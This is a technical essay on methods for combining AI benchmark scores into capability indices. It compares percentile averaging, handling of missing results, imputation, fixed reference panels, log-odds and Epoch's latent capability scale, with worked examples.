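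GPT-4.1 stays first whichever other model is removed, but the order below it can change. Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash tie if Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is removed, because Flash Lite loses to Maverick on all five tests but to Flash on only four. Palmyra X5 and GPT-4.1 mini tie if either GPT-4.1 or Llama 4 Scout is removed, and mini moves ahead if both are. Maverick, Flash, Palmyra X5 and mini also have mean scores within 0.011 of each other, on tests with only 100 questions each, so it would be reasonable to list all four as joint second.

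Adding or removing one model cannot reverse a lead of more than 100/n percentile points, where n is the number of models, because one model can change the gap between two others by at most one win per benchmark. Here the limit is 9.1 points. GPT-4.1's lead is 18.2 points, twice the limit, so overturning it would require adding or removing at least three models.

Removing models one at a time can miss a fragile lead, though. In the original five-model table, A and B both beat C, D and E on every benchmark, so removing any one of those three leaves B one win ahead. Yet adding F and G would put A ahead of B. In the seven-model table, removing F or G alone produces a tie, and only removing both puts B back in first place.

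For this reason, a builder should also remove models in groups, such as all the models from one developer or everything older than a year. The builder of an established leaderboard can also recalculate the ranking for the end of each past month, using only the models available then. If existing models often swapped places when their own scores had not changed, they will probably do so again.

Another useful comparison is the effect of changing the benchmarks. Perlitz and colleagues redrew HELM's 16 groups of tests at random, with repeats, and concluded that a different but equally valid choice of tests would quite likely have produced a different ranking and a different winner. If the choice of tests matters that much, keeping the list of models fixed won't make first place reliable.

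### Freezing the reference set

The most direct remedy is to keep the reference set fixed. The builder chooses a list of models, publishes their names, settings and scores, and compares every later model only with that list. Later models never join the list, so they don't get the half-point for tying with themselves, and they can't affect any other model's percentile rank.

Keeping the same reference set turns the percentile into a fixed table for converting scores to points. With the original five models as the reference set, any score between 20 and 60 on benchmark 2 converts to 80 points, regardless of which other models are tested. The index no longer depends only on how the current models rank against each other, so Arrow's theorem does not apply.

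Freezing the list of models makes the order stable but doesn't make it correct. If the builder freezes the list at models A to E, B will permanently rank above A, but if the list also includes F and G, A will rank above B. The builder should therefore choose the list before seeing the results, aim for a wide spread of ability, and limit how many models come from one developer.

A frozen list also hides some differences between models. F beats G on all three benchmarks, but both average 40 against the original five because no reference model scores between them on any benchmark. A longer list with more varied models reduces this problem within the range of scores it covers.

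A reference list cannot separate models that score above everything on it, because any model that beats the whole list on a benchmark gets 100. On benchmark 2, where the best reference model scores 60, scores of 61 and 95 would both get 100. Where scores rise as quickly as they did on Humanity's Last Exam, a list could stop separating the newest models within months, and most readers want to compare those models.

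The builder will then have to replace the list of reference models, perhaps once a year, and some models will change places in the ranking. If the builder publishes each list as a numbered version and scores every current model against both the old and the new one, readers can separate those changes from real progress. To add a benchmark between versions, the builder must run every reference model on it, including old ones that their developers may have withdrawn.

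## Handling benchmarks taken by different sets of models

In the checks so far, we assumed that every model had taken every benchmark. Most public score tables are largely empty, and the gaps can badly distort an average percentile. A model's percentile rank depends on both its own ability and the ability of the other models on that benchmark, so equally able models can get very different percentiles if they took different benchmarks.

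Suppose 100 models have a fixed order of ability and every test ranks them in that order. All 100 take an ordinary benchmark, but only the ten best take a hard one. Model X is the sixth best and model Y the eleventh.

| | Ordinary benchmark (100 models) | Hard benchmark (ten best models) | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 94.5 | 45 | 69.8 |
| Model Y | 89.5 | – | 89.5 |

Y's average percentile rank is almost 20 points higher than X's, although X is the better model and beat Y on the only benchmark they share. X came sixth on both of its benchmarks, but sixth out of 100 models gives a percentile rank of 94.5, while sixth out of the ten best models gives 45. Y wasn't tested on the second, harder benchmark, so its average doesn't include a similarly low rank.

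Other models suffer too. Only the two best models stay ahead of Y, while X falls to 26th place and the tenth-best model to 52nd. If a model's percentile among all models is p, and only the top t percent take a benchmark, its percentile on that benchmark is:

100 − (100 − p) × 100/t

X is 5.5 points from the top of the full list. When only a tenth of the models take the hard benchmark, that distance grows tenfold, to 55 points. If Y took it too, X would lead Y by about 72 to 47. But if Y skipped it, X would lead only when at least the 36 best models apart from Y took it.

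Averaging raw scores can also favor a model that skips a hard benchmark. If X scores 90 and 40 on two benchmarks and Y takes only the first and scores 85, Y leads by 85 to 65, even though X did better on the benchmark they both took. Percentile ranks are supposed to correct for a benchmark's difficulty, but they do so only if equally strong sets of models take each benchmark.

### Why citation data suffer less

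Authors cannot keep a paper out of its reference set, which contains nearly everything the database covers from the same field and year, good or bad. Percentile ranks average 50 in every field, so comparing them across fields is fair if the papers in each field are about equally good on average. Nobody can prove this, but it is a reasonable working assumption for fields with thousands of papers by thousands of authors. The ten models on the hard benchmark, however, are plainly much better on average than the 100 on the ordinary one.

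Bornmann, Marx and Barth advised against ranking papers within their own journals because authors could then choose their competition, as Y's developer did.

The assumption of equal quality is disputable even for whole fields. A field defined broadly may combine specialities with different citation habits, which lowers the percentile ranks of papers from the less cited speciality. Defining fields narrowly avoids this, but if a few excellent groups write most of the papers in a small speciality, their papers are ranked mainly against each other, like the ten models on the hard benchmark.

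Database coverage can cause the same kind of distortion as in the example with X and Y. If a database includes only the leading journals in one field but nearly all journals in another, papers in the first field are ranked against stronger papers. The distortion is usually milder than in that example, because a database that covers a field at all tends to include many ordinary papers.

### How models end up on a benchmark

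Evaluators concentrate on strong models. Epoch AI says in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it tends to put frontier models first and that its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for recent language models and found that developers often report newer models on different benchmarks from older ones. They also note that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, which discourages people from running expensive ones on models that few others care about.

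Developers also choose which results to publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say in one passage that about half of scores come from the model's own developer, and in another that about four fifths do. Even if the lower figure is right, developers have plenty of opportunity to select results.

When developers withhold bad results, the percentiles of the other models fall. Suppose 20 models take a benchmark and the developers of the five worst don't publish the results. The model in 15th place should have a percentile of 27.5, but it comes last of the 15 published models and gets 3.3. The five that did worse get no percentile, so the benchmark cannot lower their averages.

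A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and submit only the one they preferred. In the paper's simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

The overall size of this bias is hard to estimate. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied a standard correction for selection to scores from Papers with Code, a collection of results from research papers. The correction estimates whether the unobserved reasons for publishing a score are correlated with how good the score is. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimated correlation reached its limit of plus or minus 1, a sign that the data could not support an estimate. Among the other five, it was 0.87 for one pair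 of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. The paper treats these results as a warning about method, since a usable estimate would require a variable that affects whether a score is published but not the score itself, such as a conference's page limit.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for signs of selective reporting and of training aimed at particular tests. It estimated each model's capability once from benchmarks that major developers report and once from benchmarks that they do not. The first estimates were higher by 0.12 units on average, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the paper counted a benchmark as reported if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it, so the comparison would miss a developer that published its good results on some of those benchmarks and left out its bad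 results on others.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may report only their best scores. To reduce the effect, Epoch runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. This deals with selective reporting, but stronger models are still more likely to be tested because Epoch prefers to test frontier models.

### How empty public score tables are

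The largest collection of benchmark results is also the least complete. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes a shared repository that held more than 200,000 results in May 2026, for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. A table with a cell for every pair of model and benchmark would have over 50 million cells. By comparison, RankedAGI, a leaderboard site, has results for about a sixth of the pairs it tracks.

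| | Models | Benchmarks | Share of cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batzner and colleagues | 22,235 | 2,273 | about 0.4% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, all data | 188 | 316 | 7.6% |
| RankedAGI | 212 | 72 | 16% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 179 | 38 | 19% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, after filtering | 84 | 133 | 23.3% |

If the gaps in RankedAGI's table were random, two models would share fewer than two of its 72 benchmarks on average. The real overlap is probably larger, because people tend to run popular models on popular benchmarks. But this also means the models tested on a typical benchmark are not a random sample of all models.

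### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

A percentile can move a long way when only the comparison group changes, as a well-known dispute over GPT-4 shows. When OpenAI launched the model in March 2023, it said GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no official percentiles, and OpenAI did not document how it calculated its figure.

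In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez (2024) compared the reported score of 298 with the scores of different groups of people.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

GPT-4's 90th percentile matches an unofficial chart from a February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, so the group is weak. Excluding repeat candidates, and then also those who failed, halves GPT-4's percentile even though its answers don't change. The percentile drops much more for the essays than for the multiple-choice questions, and the gap between the two parts grows from 26 to 54 points. The comparison group therefore affects both how good the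 model looks overall and which skills look weak.

The last two rows are rougher than the first two because Martínez had no full distribution of scores for first-time candidates and assumed a bell curve, whose spread comes partly from New York's pass rate. The paper gives GPT-4's percentile among those who passed as about the 48th in its abstract but about the 45th in its results section. The 45th fits better with the paper's other numbers, which imply a percentile between 44 and 47. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first calculated the percentile rejected the criticism.

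The right comparison group depends on the question. Someone comparing GPT-4 with practising lawyers should use people who passed the bar exam, while someone asking whether it could get a licence needs only the pass mark. None of these percentiles should be averaged with GPT-4's results on other exams. OpenAI reported that the model scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on AP English Literature, an exam for secondary school pupils. Averaging that with its bar exam result would combine a rank among teenagers with a rank among law graduates.

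### How percentiles hide progress

Percentile ranks also remove any trend from an index. If every model doubled its score on a benchmark, no percentile would change. The average over the full reference set is always 50, however much models improve.

Now suppose a model comes first among 20 on a benchmark, and ten better models join each year.

| | Models | Percentile of the unchanged model | Percentile of the current best model |
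|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| After one year | 30 | 65 | 98.3 |
| After two years | 40 | 48.8 | 98.8 |
| After three years | 50 | 39 | 99 |

A reader could easily conclude that the original model had become much worse and the best models had hardly improved. For comparison, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the capability of frontier models rises each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

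Citation percentiles also remove changes that affect the whole field. This is useful for comparing universities, because a university should not rise just because researchers everywhere now write longer reference lists. But many readers of an AI index want to know how quickly the technology is improving, and the average percentile does not measure this. Percentiles calculated against a fixed set of models do, until new models beat everything in the set.

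An old model can keep a high percentile after better models are released, because developers may stop running new models on a benchmark once it is saturated. A model that came first of 20 on such a benchmark keeps its percentile of 97.5 indefinitely. A newer and far better model that comes fifth of 20 on a replacement benchmark gets only 77.5, so it ranks below the old one. An index that keeps retired benchmarks therefore favours models whose best results date from before the competition improved.

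### Repairs tested on X and Y

Index builders handle missing results in several ways. The table applies them to X and Y, and a correct method ranks X above Y.

| Method | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of available percentiles | 69.8 | 89.5 | Y |
| Shared benchmarks only | 94.5 | 89.5 | X |
| At least two benchmarks required | 69.8 | not listed | – |
| *LLM Rankings*, with penalty (lower is better) | 0.43 | 0.36 | Y |
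| Missing results counted as zero | 69.8 | 44.8 | X |
| Missing scores estimated perfectly | 94.5 | 89.5 | X |
| Average over all possible rankings | 70.0 | 69.8 | X |
| Panel of 20 reference models | 95 | 90 | X |

Using only the benchmarks that every model has taken gives the right order, but it drops the hard benchmark, which is often the one readers most need because it separates the leading models. It also leaves very little data in practice. After filtering, Zeng and Papailiopoulos had 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but at most 42 models had scores on the same four benchmarks. The maximum fell to seven models for ten benchmarks and six models for 13.

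### Minimum coverage and penalties

Many indices require a minimum number of results per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a strong model can't qualify on saturated tests alone. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) studied tests of how well models understand and act in physical settings. It required results on 8 of 12 benchmarks, which reduced its list from 152 models to 51. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried various minimums. When they required 20 scores per model and 12 per benchmark, only 41 of their 188 models and 69 of their 316 benchmarks remained, and more than half of the model-benchmark pairs still had no score.

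Requiring at least two benchmarks removes Y from the ranking, which prevents the wrong result but doesn't show where Y belongs. Y's developer can also get around the rule by running a second ordinary benchmark. If all 100 models take it, Y still averages 89.5, while X now averages 78 over its three results. The rule doesn't fix the source of the error, which is how strong the other models on those benchmarks are.

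Nemmen's *LLM Rankings* uses a scale where 0 is best and adds a penalty to a model's median percentile: 0.25 if the model has one result and 0.10 if it has two. *Robust LLM Benchmark Aggregation* divides a model's rank by the number of models, which it says makes a rank on a small expert benchmark comparable with one on a large public leaderboard. This division corrects for the number of models but not for how strong they are. Suppose model X gets 0.06 on an ordinary benchmark and 0.60 on a hard one. Its median is 0.33, and the penalty raises its final score to 0.43. Model Y has only one result, 0.11, so its final score is 0.36 and it ranks ahead of X.

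The median helps if most of a model's benchmarks are ordinary. With two ordinary results and one hard one, X's median would be 0.06 and the hard test would have no effect. With one ordinary result and two hard ones, its median would be 0.60. Developers would therefore have an incentive to keep hard benchmarks in the minority, which is odd for an index of capability.

Counting a missing result as zero puts X first, and in this example it also puts all ten of the best models above the other 90. This works only because the models that skipped the hard test are weaker. An excellent new model that had not yet taken the test would also get a zero. RankedAGI says it never treats missing data as zero, which is clearly right for a table that is 84% empty.

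### Estimating the missing scores

Another approach is imputation, or filling the gaps with estimates. If a builder correctly inferred that Y and the 89 models below it would have kept their order on the hard benchmark, X's percentile there would rise to 94.5, Y's would be 89.5, and both averages would be right.

Estimates of missing scores can be fairly good because benchmark results overlap so much. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences between models. The first reflects general capability. The second separates models that are relatively strong at coding and long texts from those relatively strong at competition mathematics and searching the web. Their method, BenchPress, uses this pattern to predict missing scores. When they hid half of each model's known results, the median error was 4.6 points. Converting scores to percentile ranks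 before fitting the same method worked almost as well as the conversion they chose, with an error of 4.66 points against 4.63.

An error of under five points can still change the order of leading models, because their scores are often closer together than that. BenchPress put about one in six pairs of models in the wrong order when at least one of the two scores was an estimate. For pairs at least five points apart, it was wrong about one time in 13. When many models have similar scores, an error of a few points can move a model by 40 or more percentile points, as in the earlier example with 12 models.

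Models with few results most need estimates, but they are also harder to predict. In a test on 27 newly released models, BenchPress had a median error of 9.2 points when it had one score for the new model, 4.83 with five scores and 2.57 with ten. Part of this improvement comes from counting the known scores as errors of zero. Y has only one result, so an estimate for it would be among the least reliable.

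The builder also has to estimate missing scores before converting them to percentiles, because a model's percentile can differ greatly between benchmarks taken by different models. Y is at the 89.5th percentile on one benchmark, but on the hard benchmark it would come last of the 11 models, at the 4.5th percentile. Reusing the 89.5th percentile there would place Y between the best and second-best models in the world.

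This risk applies to RankedAGI because it makes its estimates in percentiles. Its published formula has a term for each model's general strength and others for how particular models interact with particular benchmarks. It has no separate term for the strength of the models tested on a benchmark, so the interaction terms would have to capture that. The site limits the resulting error by ignoring low-confidence estimates and giving the rest at most three quarters of the weight of a real result.

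BenchPress and RankedAGI measure their accuracy by hiding published scores and then predicting them. This test cannot show how well they predict scores that developers chose not to publish, which may be lower than the known results suggest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that the usual guarantees for such methods assume scores are missing at random, an assumption their data do not meet. Epoch AI similarly warns that correlations between benchmarks depend on few observations and on which models people chose to test.

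Anyone who uses estimated scores in an index should label them and calculate the index both with and without them. If a model's rank depends mainly on estimates, running one or two of the missing tests is usually better than improving the estimates. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that five well-chosen benchmarks could predict the rest of a model's results with a median error of 3.93 points. That median counts the five known scores as errors of zero.

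### Averaging over all possible rankings

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) works with incomplete rankings instead of estimating scores. For each benchmark, it considers every complete ranking that keeps the tested models in their observed order, with the untested models inserted anywhere. It weights these rankings equally and calculates the share in which one model ranks above another. Adding up the results over all benchmarks gives a Borda count.

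For example, if A beat B on a benchmark that C did not take, there are three possible rankings: C first, C in the middle or C last. C therefore has a one-in-three chance of beating A and a two-in-three chance of beating B. In general, if m of n models take a benchmark, the model in place k has an expected rank of:

k × (n + 1) / (m + 1)

An untested model has an expected rank of (n + 1)/2, the middle rank. On the hard benchmark, X's expected rank is 55.1 (6 × 101/11) and Y's is 50.5. These ranks correspond to percentiles of 45.4 and 50. Across the hard and ordinary benchmarks, X's percentile averages 70.0 and Y's averages 69.8.

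So the method ranks X first by a small margin, but it still ranks Y above the seventh- to tenth-best models. It gives each untested model a 55% chance of beating X on the hard benchmark because it assumes that untested models are as likely to be strong as weak. This is much better than ignoring the missing results, which in effect gives Y another 89.5. But the method doesn't use the evidence from the ordinary benchmark that Y is weaker than all ten models that took the hard one.

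Himmi and colleagues tested the method by removing results at random from four collections of language tests and comparing the new rankings with the originals. When between 5% and 40% of the results were missing, their rankings matched the originals better than rankings from an average of the remaining scores did, by more than 10 points on a rank correlation scale. In real score tables, more than 75% of the results are usually missing, and not at random, so the experiment is weak evidence about cases like X and Y. In the experiment, the treatment of gaps did affect which model came first. The two methods put the same model first between 10% and 52% of the time, depending on the collection.

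Comparing models only with others that took the same test removes the need to rank the missing ones. *ONEBENCH to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2025) treats every test question as a small ranking of the models that answered it. It then estimates each model's strength on a simple latent capability scale, where a model with twice a rival's strength should beat it two times in three. Losing to very strong models barely lowers a model's estimate, so taking the hard test does not hurt X's position, and X stays ahead of Y because it won their only direct comparison.

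The method's rankings remained close to those from average scores even with 95% of the results missing. It needs chains of comparisons connecting all the models, and a shared baseline model, such as one that answers at random, helps provide them. One of the theoretical results it relies on, about how little data is enough, assumes the comparisons are a random sample.

### Running a shared panel on every benchmark

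The most reliable way to fix percentile ranks is to collect some of the missing data. The index's builder runs a fixed panel of models on every benchmark and ranks each model only against that panel, as with a frozen reference set. On every benchmark, a percentile of 80 then means that the model beat 80% of the panel.

Suppose the panel is 20 of the 100 models, ranked 3rd, 8th, 13th and so on down to 98th. X beats 19 of them on both benchmarks and gets 95 each time. Y beats 18 on the ordinary benchmark and gets 90. X's average is 95 whether or not it takes the hard test, so Y no longer gains an advantage over X by skipping that test.

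A smaller panel might not separate X and Y. With ten reference models, ranked 5th, 15th, 25th and so on, both would beat nine and tie at a percentile rank of 90. The builder could include more reference models near the top, where most readers look, as long as the same models still take every test.

Testing a panel of 20 models on an index of ten benchmarks takes 200 runs, and each new benchmark adds 20. Existing data supply only some of these runs. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's filtered table, at most seven models have scores on the same ten benchmarks, which is too few for a useful panel. Settings also vary between sources. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an older model that scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on the multiple-choice test MMLU because people had run the test with different software. An index builder who takes panel scores from published sources should check that the settings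 match, or run the panel again.

The panel does not make models comparable on skills that only some of them have been tested on. If X is poor at medical questions but has not been tested on the medical benchmark, its average still includes only its better subjects. An index builder can require every model in the main ranking to have at least one result in each subject, and list the others separately until someone runs the missing tests.

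## Choosing a normalisation that keeps the distances between scores

The average percentile put model B ahead of model A because it counted a one-point lead as much as a 40-point lead. Other normalisation methods keep the relative sizes of the leads on each benchmark, but they differ in how many points on one benchmark count as much as one point on another. The table shows the five models' average scores across the three benchmarks under three of these methods.

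| | Min-max | Z-score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.85 |
| Model B | 0.77 | 0.44 | 1.37 |
| Model C | 0.69 | 0.21 | 1.11 |
| Model D | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Model E | 0.00 | −1.65 | −0.55 |

All three put A first, but two of them do so only because of the weaker models on the list.

### Min-max and z-scores

Min-max normalisation uses the lowest and highest scores on each benchmark:

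min-max score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The five models cover 16 points on benchmark 1 and 58 on benchmark 2, so a point on benchmark 1 is worth 3.6 points on benchmark 2. Z-scores use the standard deviation instead of the range:

z-score = (score − mean) / standard deviation

Here the exchange rate is 3.4, nearly the same. Under either method, B's two one-point leads are worth far less than A's 40-point lead.

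Now suppose nobody had tested D and E. The remaining three models' scores span only two points on benchmark 1, so B's one-point lead there grows from 0.06 to 0.5 on the min-max scale. The same happens on benchmark 3, and B overtakes A by 0.68 to 0.67. With z-scores, B leads by 0.60 to 0.47. Both methods therefore violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, just as the average percentile does. This problem would affect an index of only the leading models more than an index of all models, because the leading models often have similar scores on older benchmarks.

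Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses min-max normalisation in its capability score for 18 models. Half the score's weight goes to general benchmarks and half to benchmarks for the risk under study, such as tests of cybersecurity knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, has or ties for the lowest score on ten of the 11 general benchmarks in the results table. Without it, the range on the mathematics test MATH-500 would shrink from 45 points to 32, and each point on that test would count for 43% more.

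Min-max normalisation depends only on the lowest and highest scores on each benchmark, so a single failed run can distort it. If a formatting error gave one model zero on benchmark 1, all the other scores would fall in the top sixth of the scale. Z-scores are usually steadier because they use every score, though an outlier also inflates the standard deviation.

Both methods also ignore how well the models did in absolute terms. Suppose 99 of 100 models score zero on a benchmark. The remaining model gets a min-max score of 1 and a z-score of 9.9, whether it scored 5% or 95%.

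### Fixing the ends of the scale

A builder can avoid this dependence on the list of models by choosing the two ends of the scale in advance. *Socio-Foundation* (2026), a paper on simulating people's behaviour, rescales each measure between bounds taken from the test's scoring rules rather than the models' results. For most accuracy tests, those bounds are 0% and 100%, so the scores don't change. Adding new models can't change the other models' results, but benchmarks with widely spread scores still have more influence on the index.

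The developer Reflection takes a different approach in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, where two existing models' scores mark the ends of the scale:

normalised score = (score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

The lower reference represents a model that Reflection wanted to match or beat, and the upper one represents a stronger model, the current target. A result of 1.2 means Beam has passed the target by a fifth of the distance between the two references. Reflection averaged these results within categories such as safety and instruction following, then averaged the categories, and used the overall average to guide development.

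During development, Reflection replaced the upper references with stronger models. The report warns that totals are comparable only if they use the same references, and the five-model table shows why. If D's score counts as 0 and A's as 1 on every benchmark, A averages 1 by definition. B gets 1.5, 0.2 and 1.5, an average of 1.07, and takes the lead. If B's score counts as 1 instead, A gets 0.67, 5 and 0.67, an average of 2.11, and leads easily. D and A are only two points apart on benchmarks 1 and 3, so using them as references magnifies B's small leads there.

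The reference models' scores should therefore be far apart on every benchmark relative to the noise. With E as the lower reference and A as the upper one, B averages 0.81 and A is ahead again. The Beam report treats the reference scores as fixed when calculating its confidence intervals, so the intervals leave out any error in those scores. An index builder could estimate that error by also resampling the questions for the reference models.

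### Logarithms and log-odds

Min-max and z-scores treat a point as equally valuable anywhere on a benchmark. Logarithms count proportional gains instead, and bibliometricians have used them as a compromise between averages and percentiles. Lundberg (2007), in *Lifting the crown*, proposed taking the logarithm of each paper's citation count before computing a z-score within the paper's reference set:

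citation z-score = (ln(citations + 1) − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the logged counts, and adding 1 before taking the log gives uncited papers a value. Suppose the logged counts in some field have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A paper with 160 citations scores 3.6 and one with 16,000 scores 8.2. At a university with 6,900 papers, like Göttingen, the second paper would add about 0.001 to the average. But the two scores are still 4.6 apart, whereas the papers' percentile ranks might both be above 99.

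The same treatment suits benchmark results without a ceiling, such as time horizons or money earned, as long as they are positive. Accuracy has a ceiling as well as a floor, so it needs a transformation that works at both ends. The usual one is the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. On benchmark 2, A's odds of a correct answer are 1.5 to 1 and B's are 1 to 4, so A's are six times B's. B's odds are 1.26 times A's on benchmark 1 and 1.12 times A's on benchmark 3. Averaging the log-odds across the benchmarks gives A odds 1.6 times as high as B's. The earlier comparison of error rates also favoured A.

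Removing D and E does not change that result, and no other choice of comparison models would put B ahead, because each model's log-odds depend only on its own scores.

Log-odds work poorly at the very top and bottom of the scale, because a score of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds. A common fix is to add half a question to both the number of correct answers and the number of wrong ones. Even then, on a test with 30 questions, going from 29 correct answers to 30 adds 1.13 to a model's log-odds, while going from 15 to 16 adds only 0.13. One lucky answer on a saturated benchmark can therefore outweigh a real improvement on a harder benchmark.

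The formula also assumes that 0% and 100% are the true limits. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a score of 30% is barely above chance. Its log-odds are −0.8, but after an adjustment for guessing they are −2.6. If 4% of the answers in benchmark 1's key were wrong, B's 96% might already be a perfect score. For a metric such as word overlap, where the best models may score below 0.2, log-odds have no clear meaning.

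### Estimating the difficulty of each benchmark

Mean log-odds treat all benchmarks as equally hard, so a model that takes only hard tests gets a low average. A latent capability scale corrects for this by estimating how hard each benchmark is from the results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does so with the logistic formula introduced earlier, which relates a score to a model's capability C, a benchmark's difficulty D and its slope a. In terms of log-odds, the formula is:

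ln(score / (1 − score)) = a × (C − D)

If all the benchmarks had the same slope and every model took them all, fitting this formula to the log-odds would rank the models by their mean log-odds, with A ahead of B. The formula is more useful when some results are missing. A strong model such as X in the previous section is no longer penalised for taking a hard test, because the fit attributes its lower score to the test's difficulty.

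The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model P took only the older one, model R took only the newer one, and both scored 50%. A third model, Q, scored 88% on the older benchmark and 27% on the newer. By the formula, Q's capability is 2 units above the older benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the newer one's, so the newer benchmark is 3 units harder. A score of 50% means capability equals difficulty, so R's capability is 3 units above P's.

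This comparison depends entirely on Q. If leaked questions had raised Q's score on the older benchmark to 95%, the newer benchmark would seem almost 4 units harder, and R would gain nearly a unit without any new results. Real benchmarks also have unknown slopes, so one shared model is not enough to link them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had to estimate 253 separate numbers for its 179 models and 38 benchmarks from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per number.

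A benchmark's slope determines how many ECI points a given difference in scores represents. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which have the same estimated difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the scale, a lead of ten percentage points therefore represents about 5 ECI points on WeirdML and 2 on ARC-AGI. Near 0% or 100%, the curve is almost flat, so the same lead represents a much bigger difference in capability, but noise also makes the estimate much less certain.

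That is why Epoch counts only scores between 10% and 90% towards its minimum of four, though it uses all of a model's scores once the model qualifies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a simpler minimum of four benchmarks. Lowering that minimum changed most capability estimates little but made more of them implausibly high or low.

### Why a model's estimate can change without new results

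Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a new result on one benchmark can shift the estimates for models that have no new results. For example, most scores on a new benchmark are near zero, so its difficulty is hard to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that its method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. The difficulty estimates should improve as better models take these benchmarks, and the capability estimates for earlier models may change as well.

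These shifts can be small for individual models but still change the estimated trend. When the same paper added about 100 results for models from before 2023, GPT-5's estimate fell from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4's rose from 1.60 to 1.62. The estimated rate of progress fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units per year. Dropping benchmarks at random gave rates between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of trials.

In principle, a new model could reverse the order of two others by changing the slopes of the benchmarks they took, so the latent scale doesn't fully satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives either. But a new model affects the others only through what its results imply about the benchmarks. An almost identical copy of B wouldn't automatically add a loss for A on every benchmark where B beat A, as it does under the average percentile.

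The units of the scale are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It now fits the index with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The two reference models have no margin of error because their scores are fixed, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

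In Epoch AI's data on leading models, for example, o3 has an ECI of 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so o3's lead is likely but not certain. In the same data, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points per year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. An average percentile would hide this difference in growth rates.

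### What the method needs

A latent scale can account for data that are missing because strong models take harder tests, but it does not correct for developers hiding bad results. If a model scored worse on an unpublished test than expected for its capability, the estimate based on its published tests is too high.

It also needs benchmarks that overlap a good deal and scores with known limits. Epoch AI leaves out tests that report Elo ratings because the formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

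Finally, one main dimension must explain most of the differences between models. The evidence for this is fairly good. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the fitted scores explained 71% of the variation on an average benchmark with more than 25 results, and 81% with more than 40. The estimated capabilities also predicted time horizons better than most individual benchmarks did. The median R² for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, well below the 0.85 mentioned earlier. This check is useful because the fit did not use time horizons, but METR's tasks mostly involve software and may not represent other skills.

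### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic computes its own version of the index, the AECI, using Epoch's method with added results from internal benchmarks. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's blog post, the company began including it in its model documentation with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published only a plot, so the consultant had to read the values off it. *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes, puts the AECI's data at about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public set, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models link the internal and public results, so the two indices are not directly comparable.

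For example, Epoch puts OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, a gap of 4.4 points. The AECI figures from December 2026 are 142.5 and 149, a gap of 6.5 points. The order is the same, but the estimated improvement is almost 50% larger.

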